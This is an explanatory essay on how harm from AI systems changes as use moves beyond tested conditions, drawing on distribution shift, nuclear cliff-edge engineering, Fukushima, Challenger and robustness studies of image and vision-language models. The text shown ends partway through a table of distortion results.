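# How harms from AI systems grow outside the conditions they were tested in

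## What counts as outside the tested conditions, and why error is not harm

Developers test an AI system before release, for example by grading a chatbot's answers or counting a driverless car's mistakes on a set of roads. The tested conditions are the range of inputs, users, tools and surroundings these tests cover. Use after release rarely stays within that range. Customers type requests nobody foresaw, a hospital replaces its scanner, or a driverless car encounters snow for the first time. Engineers and researchers disagree about how harm changes as use moves further outside the tested conditions. It might rise sharply past some point, rise gradually, or have no regular relationship to distance from those conditions.

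Even ordinary software cannot be tested on every possible input. Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that any non-trivial program accepts far more combinations of inputs than a team could ever run, and that an input that works may differ from one that fails by a single bit out of thousands. They proposed sampling test cases from an operational profile, which lists the inputs a program receives in real use and the relative frequency of each. If testers draw their cases at random from that profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate users later see.

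A failure rate therefore depends on both the software and how it is used. Suppose a cash machine fails on one foreign card in fifty and never on a domestic one. In a town where 1% of cards are foreign, it fails once in 5,000 withdrawals. At an airport where half the cards are foreign, the same machine fails once in 100. Even if the testers tried both kinds of card, the failure rate they measured in the town would be wrong for the airport because the mix of cards is different.

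Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they designed a driving system to function, including places, weather, times of day and kinds of road. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer sets the domain's boundary, and the vehicle must detect conditions such as rain, fog, light level and lane markings. It must also anticipate leaving the domain and, on reaching the edge, slow to a standstill in the safest place available. A domain can be as small as a parking area. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for automated valet parking, where the car moves at no more than 30 km/h.

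A system may not have learned all of its declared domain, so a car can be well within its official limits and still meet situations its software can't handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the rare sign from the handful of training images that show it. Both signs are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that is absent from, or very rare in, the training and test data. The model may also miss a sign that the data did cover, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

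For general-purpose models the boundary is even vaguer. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed defining operational design domains for these models too. She argued that without them nobody can evaluate the risk, because the models have too many possible applications. She noted that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. However, engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot specify the operating conditions well, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out. If nobody has declared a domain, the tested conditions are whatever the developer's tests happened to cover.

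### Changed inputs, changed base rates, changed answers

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. The standard definitions depend on which probabilities involving the input *x* and the correct answer *y* change and which stay the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the correct answer for any given input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The brightness and contrast are new, but the correct label for a pedestrian is unchanged.

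In label shift, or a change in base rates, the frequency of each answer, *p(y)*, changes, but each kind of case looks the same as before, so *p(x|y)* stays constant. For example, a program that flags likely influenza from patients' symptoms might catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. In January, 100 in every 1,000 patients have influenza, so the program raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones. In June, only 10 in 1,000 have it, so the program raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The total number of errors, including missed cases, barely changes, from 55 in January to about 51 in June, but the share of alarms that are false rises from a third to about 85%. A doctor who treats every flagged patient in June is therefore mostly treating people who don't have influenza.

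Concept shift, a change in the relation between input and correct answer, is harder to detect. The distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, stays fixed while *p(y|x)* changes. Suppose a phone app uses photographs to tell households whether items can be recycled, and the council starts to accept yoghurt pots. Households still submit the same kinds of photographs, but the app is now wrong about nearly all the yoghurt pots, which it used to get right. Measuring the distance between the new photographs and the test photographs would not reveal the problem.

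A system moved to a new setting often faces several of these changes at once. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the traffic, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers expected.

### From error to harm

An error rate is the share of inputs on which the system gives a wrong output, regardless of the consequences. Harm is the loss people suffer. Safety engineers have long distinguished the two. Khlaaf does the same, reserving "failure" for a system's inability to perform a required function, "hazard" for a condition that can lead to harm, and "risk" for the probability of a hazard multiplied by its severity. She adds that the relationship between individual failures and accidents may be difficult to determine. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* similarly notes that performance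 may drop when a system leaves its operational design domain without causing a safety problem.

For a system in wide use, it helps to split the product into four:

harm = number of uses × error rate × chance the error is not caught × loss per uncaught error

The equation is exact if each factor is averaged over the right group, which for the last factor means only the errors that reviewers missed. An analyst who uses the average loss over all errors instead may badly underestimate the harm, since the errors that reviewers miss can also be the more harmful ones.

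Each factor can move when conditions change, and they need not move together.

Use of a system can grow while the system itself stays the same. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, make this point about public crash reports for automated vehicles. A company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities for a reportable crash, so a raw count reflects both how the cars behave and how much they drive. They contrast such counts with a study of Waymo's driverless taxis that measured crashes relative to 7.14 million miles driven. Heavier use also tends to bring new conditions, because as a product spreads, it reaches people unlike its first users.

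The error rate depends on the mix of cases, as with the cash machine, and on how badly the system handles the new ones. It can also stay the same while the kind of error changes, as with the influenza program.

The chance that an error goes uncaught depends on who or what checks the output. A reviewer who has seen a thousand ordinary cases may not recognise a wrong answer to an unusual one. But unusual inputs sometimes produce garbled output, which is easy to spot. Any checker can also review only a limited number of outputs, which becomes important below.

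The loss per uncaught error depends on what the output controls. If a valet-parking system overlooks a person, the car is travelling at 30 km/h or less. The same car has four times as much kinetic energy at 60 km/h as at 30 km/h, and sixteen times as much at 120 km/h, so the same error can do more harm even if the perception software is no worse.

Because the factors multiply, harm can grow faster than any one of them. For example, if conditions become stranger, the error rate might rise steadily from 1% to 2% to 3%, and the loss per uncaught error from £100 to £200 to £300. Over 10,000 uses with no errors caught, the harm would then rise from £10,000 to £40,000 to £90,000.

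A system that carries out a damaging request perfectly has made no error in the sense used here, so the four factors do not measure the damage. Khlaaf objects to developers who treat a system as safe once it does what they intended, because what they intended can itself harm others.

### Proportional, convex and threshold growth

Harm can be plotted against a measure of stress, such as the share of unfamiliar cases. Growth is proportional when each equal step of stress adds the same amount of harm. The line need not start at zero, since even familiar cases produce some errors. Growth is convex when each equal step adds more harm than the one before, as in the £10,000, £40,000, £90,000 example. A threshold is a level of stress below which harm barely changes and above which it jumps or begins to climb. Engineers call the abrupt kind a cliff edge.

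Measurements at two levels of stress cannot tell these apart, because a straight line runs through any two points. Three equally spaced levels can show whether the second step added more than the first. Finding a threshold takes closely spaced measurements around the suspected place. On a smooth curve, halving the gap between two levels roughly halves the difference in harm between them; across a jump, the difference stays about as large however small the gap. A corner shows up as two different slopes on either side. (Strictly, a flat stretch followed by a steady climb is also convex. The practical difference is whether the bend is spread out or concentrated at one point, because a concentrated bend gives little warning.)

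The shape of the harm curve is hard to establish for two reasons. First, the share of unfamiliar cases has a natural scale, but the degree of unfamiliarity does not, and stretching or squeezing parts of that axis can turn a straight line into a curve. A claim that harm is convex in "distance from the tests" therefore means little without a stated measure of distance. Second, severe harm is rare. Lin and colleagues note that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes between driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles, so the harm curve may be impractical to measure directly. Testers can often measure errors before review, errors after review and the harm from a sample of errors, and then work out which factor makes the curve bend.

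The quantity on the horizontal axis also matters. For software that nobody changes, Musa and Ackerman give a straight line, μ(τ) = λτ, where μ is the expected number of failures, τ the running time and λ a constant. This line plots failures against the amount of use, and it holds only while the operational profile stays fixed. It does not give the value of λ after the profile changes.

### An illustration: a straight line that turns into a threshold

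The following numbers are invented. A system makes 10,000 decisions a day. It errs on 1% of familiar cases and 10% of unfamiliar ones, and these two rates never change. If *u* is the unfamiliar share, written as a fraction, the expected number of errors a day is

10,000 × [0.01 × (1 − *u*) + 0.10 × *u*] = 100 + 900*u*

which is a straight line: nine more errors for every extra percentage point of unfamiliar cases. Now add human reviewers. Suppose first that they catch every error until they have caught 150 in a day, and no more after that. Then suppose instead that they catch 90% of errors, however many there are.

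| Unfamiliar cases | Errors a day | Uncaught, if reviewers catch up to 150 | Uncaught, if reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | 0 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 280 | 130 | 28 |
| 40% | 460 | 310 | 46 |

With the fixed limit, reviewers catch every error until the share of unfamiliar cases reaches about 5.6%, and every additional error beyond that gets through. The model itself has no such threshold. A manager who watches only uncaught errors sees none at 5% and could easily conclude that the system handles unfamiliar cases well, even though it already gets a tenth of them wrong. If reviewers instead catch a fixed share of errors, uncaught errors rise in a straight line as the share of unfamiliar cases grows.

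In practice the corner is less sharp, because the number of errors varies from day to day. If errors occur independently and average 145 a day, roughly one day in three will have more than 150. Even at the 5% mix, then, two or three errors a day would get through on average, which is a small warning for anyone who checks. A higher workload can also push errors past the threshold, even if the mix of cases stays the same. If the workload doubles to 20,000 decisions at the 5% mix, the system makes 290 errors a day and 140 go uncaught, although the error rate is still 1.45%.

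The example does not show which pattern real systems follow, and there are four main views. The first, from engineering, is that a system withstands stress up to some limit, beyond which harm rises sharply. The second, based on measurements of machine-learning models, is that performance declines gradually as conditions move away from those tested. Third, many software engineers would say that distance from the tested conditions predicts little, because a design fault causes a failure whenever its trigger occurs, whether conditions are familiar or not. The fourth view is that harm depends mainly on what the system can do and what it is connected to.

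Much of the disagreement is about three questions. Do errors accumulate over a long run of actions, or does the system recover from them? Does safe behaviour break down before ability does, leaving a system that is competent but unsafe? What can a test result guarantee once conditions have changed?

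## The view that harm rises sharply past an edge

Engineers who build dams, bridges and power stations have good reasons to expect a threshold. A structure bears loads with little or no damage until a load exceeds its strength, and then it breaks. Nuclear engineers have developed this reasoning in great detail because they must choose, before construction, how severe an earthquake or flood a plant has to survive.

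Their choice becomes part of the plant's design basis, the set of conditions and events that its equipment must withstand. For a natural hazard, the design basis includes a number such as a flood height, and the safety systems must keep working during and after any event up to that size. In its 2016 guidance on plant design, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the yearly probability of these design events at about 1 in 10,000. Engineers have too little data to measure how often such rare events happen, so they rely on models of earthquakes and tsunamis, which may be wrong.

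The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safety glossary defines a cliff edge effect as an abrupt transition between states of a facility that follows a small change in a parameter or input and results in severely abnormal conditions. An enormous earthquake that wrecks a plant is not an example of this if a slightly weaker one would have done nearly as much damage.

According to the 2016 guidance, the failure of one key item, such as the containment around a reactor, can produce a cliff edge. However, the IAEA considers cliff edges more likely when a single change affects many items at once, as when a flood exceeds the design value. Suppose a plant has three pumps, any one of which can cool the reactor, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. But if all three stand on the same basement floor, a few extra centimetres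 of water can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Designers therefore add a margin, so that a plant can survive conditions somewhat worse than its design basis. For example, engineers in countries with few earthquakes commonly check that shaking 50% stronger than the design level would not damage the reactor core. Under the approach in the IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), engineers assess the margin for the whole installation and pay special attention to failures that involve cliff edges.

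### Fukushima Daiichi

The term "cliff edge" came into wide use after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The following heights come from the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident.

| Height | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 3.1 m | Flood level in the original design, from a 1960 tsunami observed at a port in the same prefecture |
| 4–5 m | First wave in 2011 |
| 5.5 m | Tsunami height for which engineers designed the seawalls |
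| 6.1 m | Estimate of the maximum tsunami in 2009 by TEPCO, the plant's operator |
| 14–15 m | Second wave in 2011 |

The two 2011 figures are run-up heights, the height of the water at its furthest point inland, so they are not exactly comparable to the height of a wall.

The earthquake struck at 14:46. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and most of the cooling systems needed electricity. The shaking had damaged power lines and switching equipment, which cut off the plant's outside supply. Emergency diesel generators started automatically, as designed, and the loss of outside power had not yet harmed the reactors.

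The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls held it back. About ten minutes after that, the second wave came over the walls and flooded the shoreline pumps that supplied cooling water to most of the generators. It then entered the buildings and soaked the electrical equipment on the lower floors. Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator that apparently escaped damage, but the switchgear for both was in a basement that flooded. Of the plant's 13 emergency generators, only one, at Unit 6, kept running.

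The designers had sized the batteries to run a unit for eight hours without other power. But the water reached the batteries or their connections in Units 1, 2 and 4, which lost battery power within 10 to 15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer see the water level or pressure in their reactors. At Unit 1, they had followed normal procedure and stopped the cooling system just before the wave hit, and they could not restart it afterwards. Unit 3 kept its batteries, and its core cooling lasted into the next day. The fuel eventually melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, and hydrogen exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4.

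*Development of Seismic Countermeasures Against Cliff Edges for Enhancement of Comprehensive Safety* (Takada, Itoi and colleagues, 2019) describes the accident as a series of cliff edges: the loss of outside power, the loss of the diesel generators and seawater pumps, the loss of cooling, the damage to the fuel and the hydrogen explosions. The flooding of the generators fits the definition best, because the wave had to rise only slightly above the level of the equipment to disable much of it. The damage to the fuel fits less well if the stress is the time without cooling, because the cores took hours to overheat. A chain of events can therefore contain both abrupt and gradual steps.

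Exceeding the design basis did not always cause harm. The shaking at Units 1 to 5 was also significantly stronger than the designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no sign that it caused notable damage to safety equipment. The builders had allowed generous margins for earthquakes and much smaller ones for floods. The position of the equipment mattered too. Unit 6's surviving generator was in a separate building on higher ground. It later powered Unit 5 too, and both units reached a stable shutdown on 20 March without their fuel melting.

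### Fragility curves

Engineers rarely know exactly how much load a structure can take. They describe what they do know with a fragility curve, which gives the probability of failure at each level of load. A common form is

P(failure at load *a*) = Φ(ln(*a*/*m*)/β)

Here *m* is the median capacity, the load at which the structure is as likely to fail as to survive, and β is the spread around it. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

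With *m* = 1.0 and β = 0.4, a load of 0.5 gives ln(0.5)/0.4 = −0.693/0.4 = −1.73. The probability of a value more than 1.73 standard deviations below the mean is about 4%. The table's second column gives results for other loads, and the third uses a smaller spread, β = 0.1. The fourth uses β = 0.4 again and gives the chance that three backups all fail if their strengths vary independently.

| Load | One component, β = 0.4 | One component, β = 0.1 | Three backups, β = 0.4 |
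|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | almost 0 | 0.007% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1.25 | 71% | 99% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 84% | almost 100% | 60% |

With β = 0.1, the component has nearly a cliff edge. With β = 0.4, the probability of failure rises over a wide range of loads and is steepest at about 0.85. Below that load the curve is convex, and above it each further step adds less than the one before, because the component has probably failed already. Any harm with an upper limit can grow faster and faster for a while, but its growth eventually slows as it nears that limit.

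The spread β reflects both real differences between components and engineers' uncertainty about them. If a wall gives way at one exact load but nobody knows which, its fragility curve will rise gradually even though the wall will fail all at once. A gradual fragility curve is therefore not evidence of gradual failure. Similarly, if a thousand walls have different strengths and each collapses suddenly, the number of collapsed walls still rises smoothly with the load.

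The backups may explain why protected systems tend to have thresholds. Doubling the load from 0.5 to 1.0 makes a single component about 12 times as likely to fail, but makes all three about 1,700 times as likely to fail together. Protection therefore removes nearly all the harm at low loads and much less at high ones. Similarly, a seawall prevents waves from doing any damage until one comes over the top.

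### A test that needs no probabilities

A fragility curve requires estimates of *m* and β, which may not exist for a new system. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, looked for a way to detect fragility without knowing the probabilities.

Their definition starts from an outcome *x*, such as a firm's yearly profit, where low values are bad. Ω is a central reference value, *K* is a bad level well below it, and *f* is the probability density of *x*. They then define two quantities:

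*s* = ∫ (Ω − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* below Ω

ξ = ∫ (Ω − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* below *K*

The first, *s*, measures the ordinary spread of outcomes on the bad side. The second, ξ, counts only the very bad outcomes. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows as *s* grows, ∂ξ/∂*s*. For example, suppose a firm gains or loses £10 million each year with equal probability, and a loss of more than £15 million would ruin it. With Ω = 0, *s* is 5 and ξ is 0. If the swings double to £20 million, *s* rises to 10, and ξ rises to 10 because every loss is now ruinous. Since *s* has grown by 5 and ξ by 10, the fragility over that step is 2.

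Taleb and Douady then connect fragility to the shape of harm. They prove that, under certain conditions, an outcome is more fragile than the stress behind it if losses accelerate as the stress grows. (They count harm as a negative number and so call this shape concave. With harm as a positive number, it is convex.)

They also argue that anything that has survived for long must have this shape. If a one-millimetre jump did a proportional share of the injury from a thirty-foot jump, people would die from walking around their living rooms for a few hours. The planet has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and houses survive them. Since small shocks vastly outnumber large ones, an object damaged in proportion to the size of each shock would already have broken.

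The practical test needs a loss function *L* that gives the harm at each level of stress. It compares the average loss at two levels, one slightly higher than *x* and one slightly lower, with the loss at *x* itself:

*H* = [*L*(*x* + Δ) + *L*(*x* − Δ)]/2 − *L*(*x*)

If *H* is positive, variation in the stress raises the average loss, even when the average stress stays the same. In the earlier example where the error rate and the loss per error both rose, the harm at three equally spaced levels of stress was £10,000, £40,000 and £90,000. The average of the first and last is £50,000, £10,000 more than the harm at the middle level, so the system is fragile around that level. If the harm had been £10,000, £40,000 and £70,000, *H* would be zero.

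The calculation does not use the probability of any level of stress, and it tolerates some errors in the loss estimates. If an analyst overstates every loss by £5,000, the figures become £15,000, £45,000 and £95,000, and *H* is still £10,000. An error that grows in proportion to the stress also cancels out. Taleb and Douady compare this to a faulty ruler, which cannot give a child's height but can still show that the child is growing.

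The result depends on the size of Δ, though, and an analyst who tries only small variations will miss the edge. Suppose a seawall stops every wave up to 5.5 m, and any higher wave causes £100 million of damage. For an expected wave of 5 m and a Δ of 0.3 m, all three losses are zero, so *H* is zero. With a Δ of 2 m, the 7 m wave comes over the wall, and *H* is £50 million.

A second difficulty is that the test needs the loss at *x* + Δ, which nobody has measured if the system was tested only up to *x*. Analysts do not need to know the probability of a more severe condition, but they still need some idea of what would happen in it.

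### Challenger: a forecast from warmer launches

The managers of the space shuttle programme faced this difficulty in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast for the launch of Challenger was about 31°F (−1°C), and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, but the company's managers overruled them. Hot gas leaked through a joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing the seven people on board.

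Heat or gas had damaged O-rings on seven of the 23 earlier launches with records. The discussion before the launch concentrated on those seven, which took place at temperatures between 53°F and 75°F and show no clear relationship between temperature and damage. The pattern becomes visible when the 16 launches without damage are included, because all of them took place at 66°F or above. O-rings were damaged on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of the 19 warmer ones.

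Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, later fitted a curve to all 23 launches. For each of the six main O-rings in these joints, they estimated the probability of damage *p* at a temperature of *t* degrees Fahrenheit as

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

This gives about 3% at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. Damage to an O-ring did not always lead to disaster, so they also estimated how likely damage was to lead to the loss of the shuttle. They estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure to be at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

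On the fitted curve, the chance of damage rises smoothly as the temperature falls, with no sharp edge, although the loss itself is all or nothing. The managers could have seen the danger without knowing of any threshold, because the trend was already present in the data from earlier launches. Engineers also had a physical reason to expect the trend to continue, since cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal a gap.

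But the 82% is much less certain than the 26%. No launch had taken place between 31°F and 53°F, so another curve could fit the data from all 23 launches and still give a quite different estimate at 31°F.

### Physical edges and the edge of knowledge

Takada and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cliff edge. At a physical cliff edge, a slight rise in stress suddenly changes the state of the system, as when shaking becomes strong enough to disable a pump and its backup at once. At a knowledge-oriented cliff edge, the system enters conditions where engineers' theory, data or simplifying assumptions no longer hold, and uncertainty about its behaviour suddenly increases. One of their examples is a simple linear model of a building that actually bends non-linearly.

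They find both physical failures and a failure of knowledge at Fukushima. The physical failures were the loss of power and cooling. Earlier, seismologists had concluded from about 300 years of records that no earthquake above magnitude 8.5 would occur in the region, but the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0. Past tsunamis had also been lower near the plant than further north, which made the danger look smaller.

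The limit of knowledge was less sharp than described above. According to the IAEA, a trial calculation TEPCO made between 2007 and 2009 predicted that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast would cause a tsunami of about 15 m, close to the height of the real one. TEPCO had not accepted this estimate when the tsunami came. It and others had asked for further study of the method, and no extra protection was in place.

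The edge of the tested range is, by itself, only an edge of knowledge. Testers stop where their time, money or imagination runs out. If a team had spent another week trying new inputs, the tested range would have been wider, but the system would have behaved the same unless the team changed it because of the results. The strong shaking at Fukushima crossed an edge of knowledge but not a physical one. A physical edge can also lie within well-understood conditions, such as the top of a seawall whose height everyone knows.

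An edge of knowledge still matters for safety because, when harm is convex, uncertainty about the stress raises the expected loss, just as variation does. If the next wave to hit the 5.5 m seawall will certainly be 5 m, the expected damage is zero. If it is equally likely to be 3 m or 7 m, the average is still 5 m but the expected damage is £50 million. Developers who know little about conditions outside their tests therefore have a reason for caution even without evidence of a threshold there. The reason is weaker if harm grows in proportion to stress, because the effects of higher and lower stress than expected then cancel out on average.

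Takada and colleagues suggest some remedies, which they describe as still conceptual. Engineers can extend what they know through experiments, compare the results of different methods, or add devices that reduce uncertainty, such as a fail-safe. They can also have a system move slowly from known into unknown conditions, so that they have time to notice trouble.

### How far the reasoning applies to AI

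Physical loads have a natural scale, such as metres of water or degrees of temperature, and a larger load is usually worse. So an engineer who finds damage from cold at 53°F can reasonably worry about 31°F.

The inputs of an AI system often have neither property. Suppose a developer tests a medical chatbot on questions in English about adults. A question in French about an adult and a question in English about a newborn are both outside the tests, but no obvious scale shows which is further out. A measure based on vocabulary might put the French question further out, but a doctor would worry more about the question about the newborn.

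Harm need not keep rising as conditions move further from those a system was tested in. Light fog may cause errors in a car's perception software without triggering any alarm, while thick fog may lead the car to detect that it has left its operational design domain and stop. In that case, harm rises and then falls as the fog thickens, and a curve fitted only to data from light fog would wrongly predict that it keeps rising.

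Some AI systems do face loads like those in engineering. A camera receives less light as evening falls, and below some level it cannot distinguish a pedestrian from the background. A language model can accept only a limited length of text, and any text beyond that is lost or refused. Human reviewers can check only so many outputs a day, which produced the threshold in the earlier example of 10,000 daily decisions. For these loads, engineers can draw something like a fragility curve and look for an edge.

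The European rule that an automated vehicle must stop at the edge of its domain treats that edge as a threshold. The rule makes sense even if the risk does not jump there, because the manufacturer has shown much less about how the car behaves outside the domain than inside it. Stopping a car in a car park also does little harm, but stopping a system that controls a patient's breathing can itself harm the patient.

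*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a threshold in the performance of reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers tested them on puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero past a certain size. The researchers concluded that the models of that time lacked a general ability to reason through longer problems.

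This puzzle does get harder as disks are added, but counting disks makes the collapse look sharper than it is. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, so a fall in accuracy over three disks covers a roughly eightfold increase in moves. Critics also pointed out that a complete list of moves for the largest towers would not fit within the models' maximum output. That limit is a real threshold, but it cannot explain failures on towers whose solutions fitted easily. The experiment also measured only wrong answers to puzzles, which cause no harm, so it supports a threshold in error rather than in harm.

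Taleb and Douady's argument from survival is also weaker for AI. It applies to a cup or a house because each small shock hits the same object, which would have broken long ago if small shocks did proportional damage. A chatbot's errors mostly hurt different people. If it gives 1,000 users bad advice that costs each £20, the total harm is £20,000. With 10,000 users, it is £200,000. The harm grows in proportion to the number of users, and the chatbot can stay in service because its users bear the losses.

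The engineers' point about protection applies more directly, because developers normally correct the faults that their tests reveal. A system's record may therefore be better in tested conditions than anywhere else, just as a seawall prevents damage only from waves below its top. Error is likely to increase outside the tested conditions, but how steeply depends on how well the corrections work in new ones, which developers have to measure.

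AI systems can also fail from a common cause. Thousands of organisations may use copies of the same model, and every copy has the same faults. If the model makes errors on a new tax form, every accountant who relies on it can receive wrong figures in the same week. An office that uses a second copy as a check may get the same wrong figures again, in which case the second copy gives little protection.

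## The view that performance falls off gradually

Machine-learning researchers can measure how steeply errors rise by corrupting a trained model's inputs a little at a time and counting the mistakes at each step. In these experiments, accuracy usually declines over a wide range of conditions and seldom collapses at a single point. People who hold the gradual view expect a model that passes its tests to do somewhat worse on slightly unfamiliar inputs and worse again on stranger ones, with no sudden drop in between.

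Many experts describe the drop in performance in harsher terms. For instance, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that traditional learning algorithms break down when the distribution of inputs changes.

### An early test of brittleness

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) examined the common complaint that AI is brittle, which Lohn took to mean that a system works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them. He doubted both parts of that claim.

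For the second half, he picked 1,000 photographs at random from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers. He damaged them in ten ways: three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, covering part of the picture with one large patch, and covering about the same area with many small ones. He applied each kind of damage at ten levels, which for most kinds ran from slight but noticeable to severe. He then tested five well-known networks on the damaged photographs without retraining the networks.

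Most of the curves sloped down gradually, but some dropped suddenly. Under one common kind of blur, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off far above chance. With one large patch, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. The matching error curve would look convex, partly because Lohn plotted his results against the length of the patch's side, and doubling the side quadruples the area the patch hides.

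The networks also had different weaknesses. VGG-16 and VGG-19 held up fairly well when the brightness changed. Inception did badly on that test but was comparatively steady under noise. A smooth curve for one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even on the same photographs.

Some decline is unavoidable because a blurred photograph contains less information than a sharp one, so a fairer test would compare the networks with people. Lohn did not test people on his photographs, but he cited published results comparing Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the mid-2010s, with human listeners. The figures are word error rates, roughly the share of words each got wrong.

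| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, read aloud | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% |
| European accents | 18.44% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

Lohn concluded that the system's performance declined gradually and by about as much as people's. In relative terms, though, the system declined more: its errors quadrupled between clean speech and real noise, while people's doubled. Lohn acknowledged that the training data may have included similar accents and noise, in which case some of these recordings were not unfamiliar to the system.

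### Small falls in accuracy, large rises in error

Accuracy figures can make a serious decline look minor. If accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99%, errors rise tenfold, from one in 1,000 uses to one in 100. The same 0.9-point fall from 80% to 79.1% raises errors by less than 5%. Someone who has to deal with the errors could be overwhelmed by the first change but would hardly notice the second.

A gradual decline in performance helps little if the error rate is already too high in familiar conditions. This matters most in industries that demand very few failures. The least strict level in the aviation standards that Lohn reviewed allows about one failure in 1,000 hours. A system that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so it would need an accuracy of about 99.999997% if every error counted as a failure. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 were right less than 90% of the time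 on their first guess. Engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts, for example by adding an independent backup, but the gap here is very large.

Lohn proposed that certifiers set separate reliability requirements for five levels of increasingly unfamiliar input: in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat out-of-distribution, far out and very far out. Certifiers would estimate how often each level occurs in use and then check the system's error rate at that level. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly separates performance on familiar data from performance on data with some variation. It adds a measure of how well the system recognises data that is significantly different.

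The following invented figures show why the levels are useful.

| Inputs | Uses | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95,000 | 0.1% | 95 |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Very unfamiliar | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The very unfamiliar inputs make up 1% of uses but cause about 60% of the errors. A developer who reported only the overall accuracy of 99.7% would hide this.

A system that recognises an unfamiliar input may still have to act on it. As Lohn pointed out, a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. It has to swerve or keep going, so its developer needs to know both whether it can detect strange conditions and how well it drives in them.

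### Vision-language models

Newer experiments use vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. Anyone can download these models, and none is among the most capable commercial systems. They have between 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

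The researchers distorted the pictures in 49 ways and left the wording of the questions alone. They applied 42 of the distortions at three strengths each, while the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, had only one setting each, for a total of 133 settings. They used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, where the answer usually depends on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder test of professional knowledge. The main results cover the nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning first.

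On undistorted MMBench pictures, these nine models scored between 85% and 91%. Pairing each model with each of the 42 adjustable distortions gives 378 combinations. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point in 80% of these combinations at the mildest strength, compared with 25% at the greatest. It fell by more than ten points in two combinations at the mildest strength, nine at the middle one and 38 at the greatest. Overall, this is the pattern we would expect if performance falls off gradually.

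Individual distortions varied much more. The next table gives the average fall in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, for the Qwen models.

| Distortion | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shot noise (graininess) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Upsampling (a change of resolution) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
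| Glass blur (as if through frosted glass) | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

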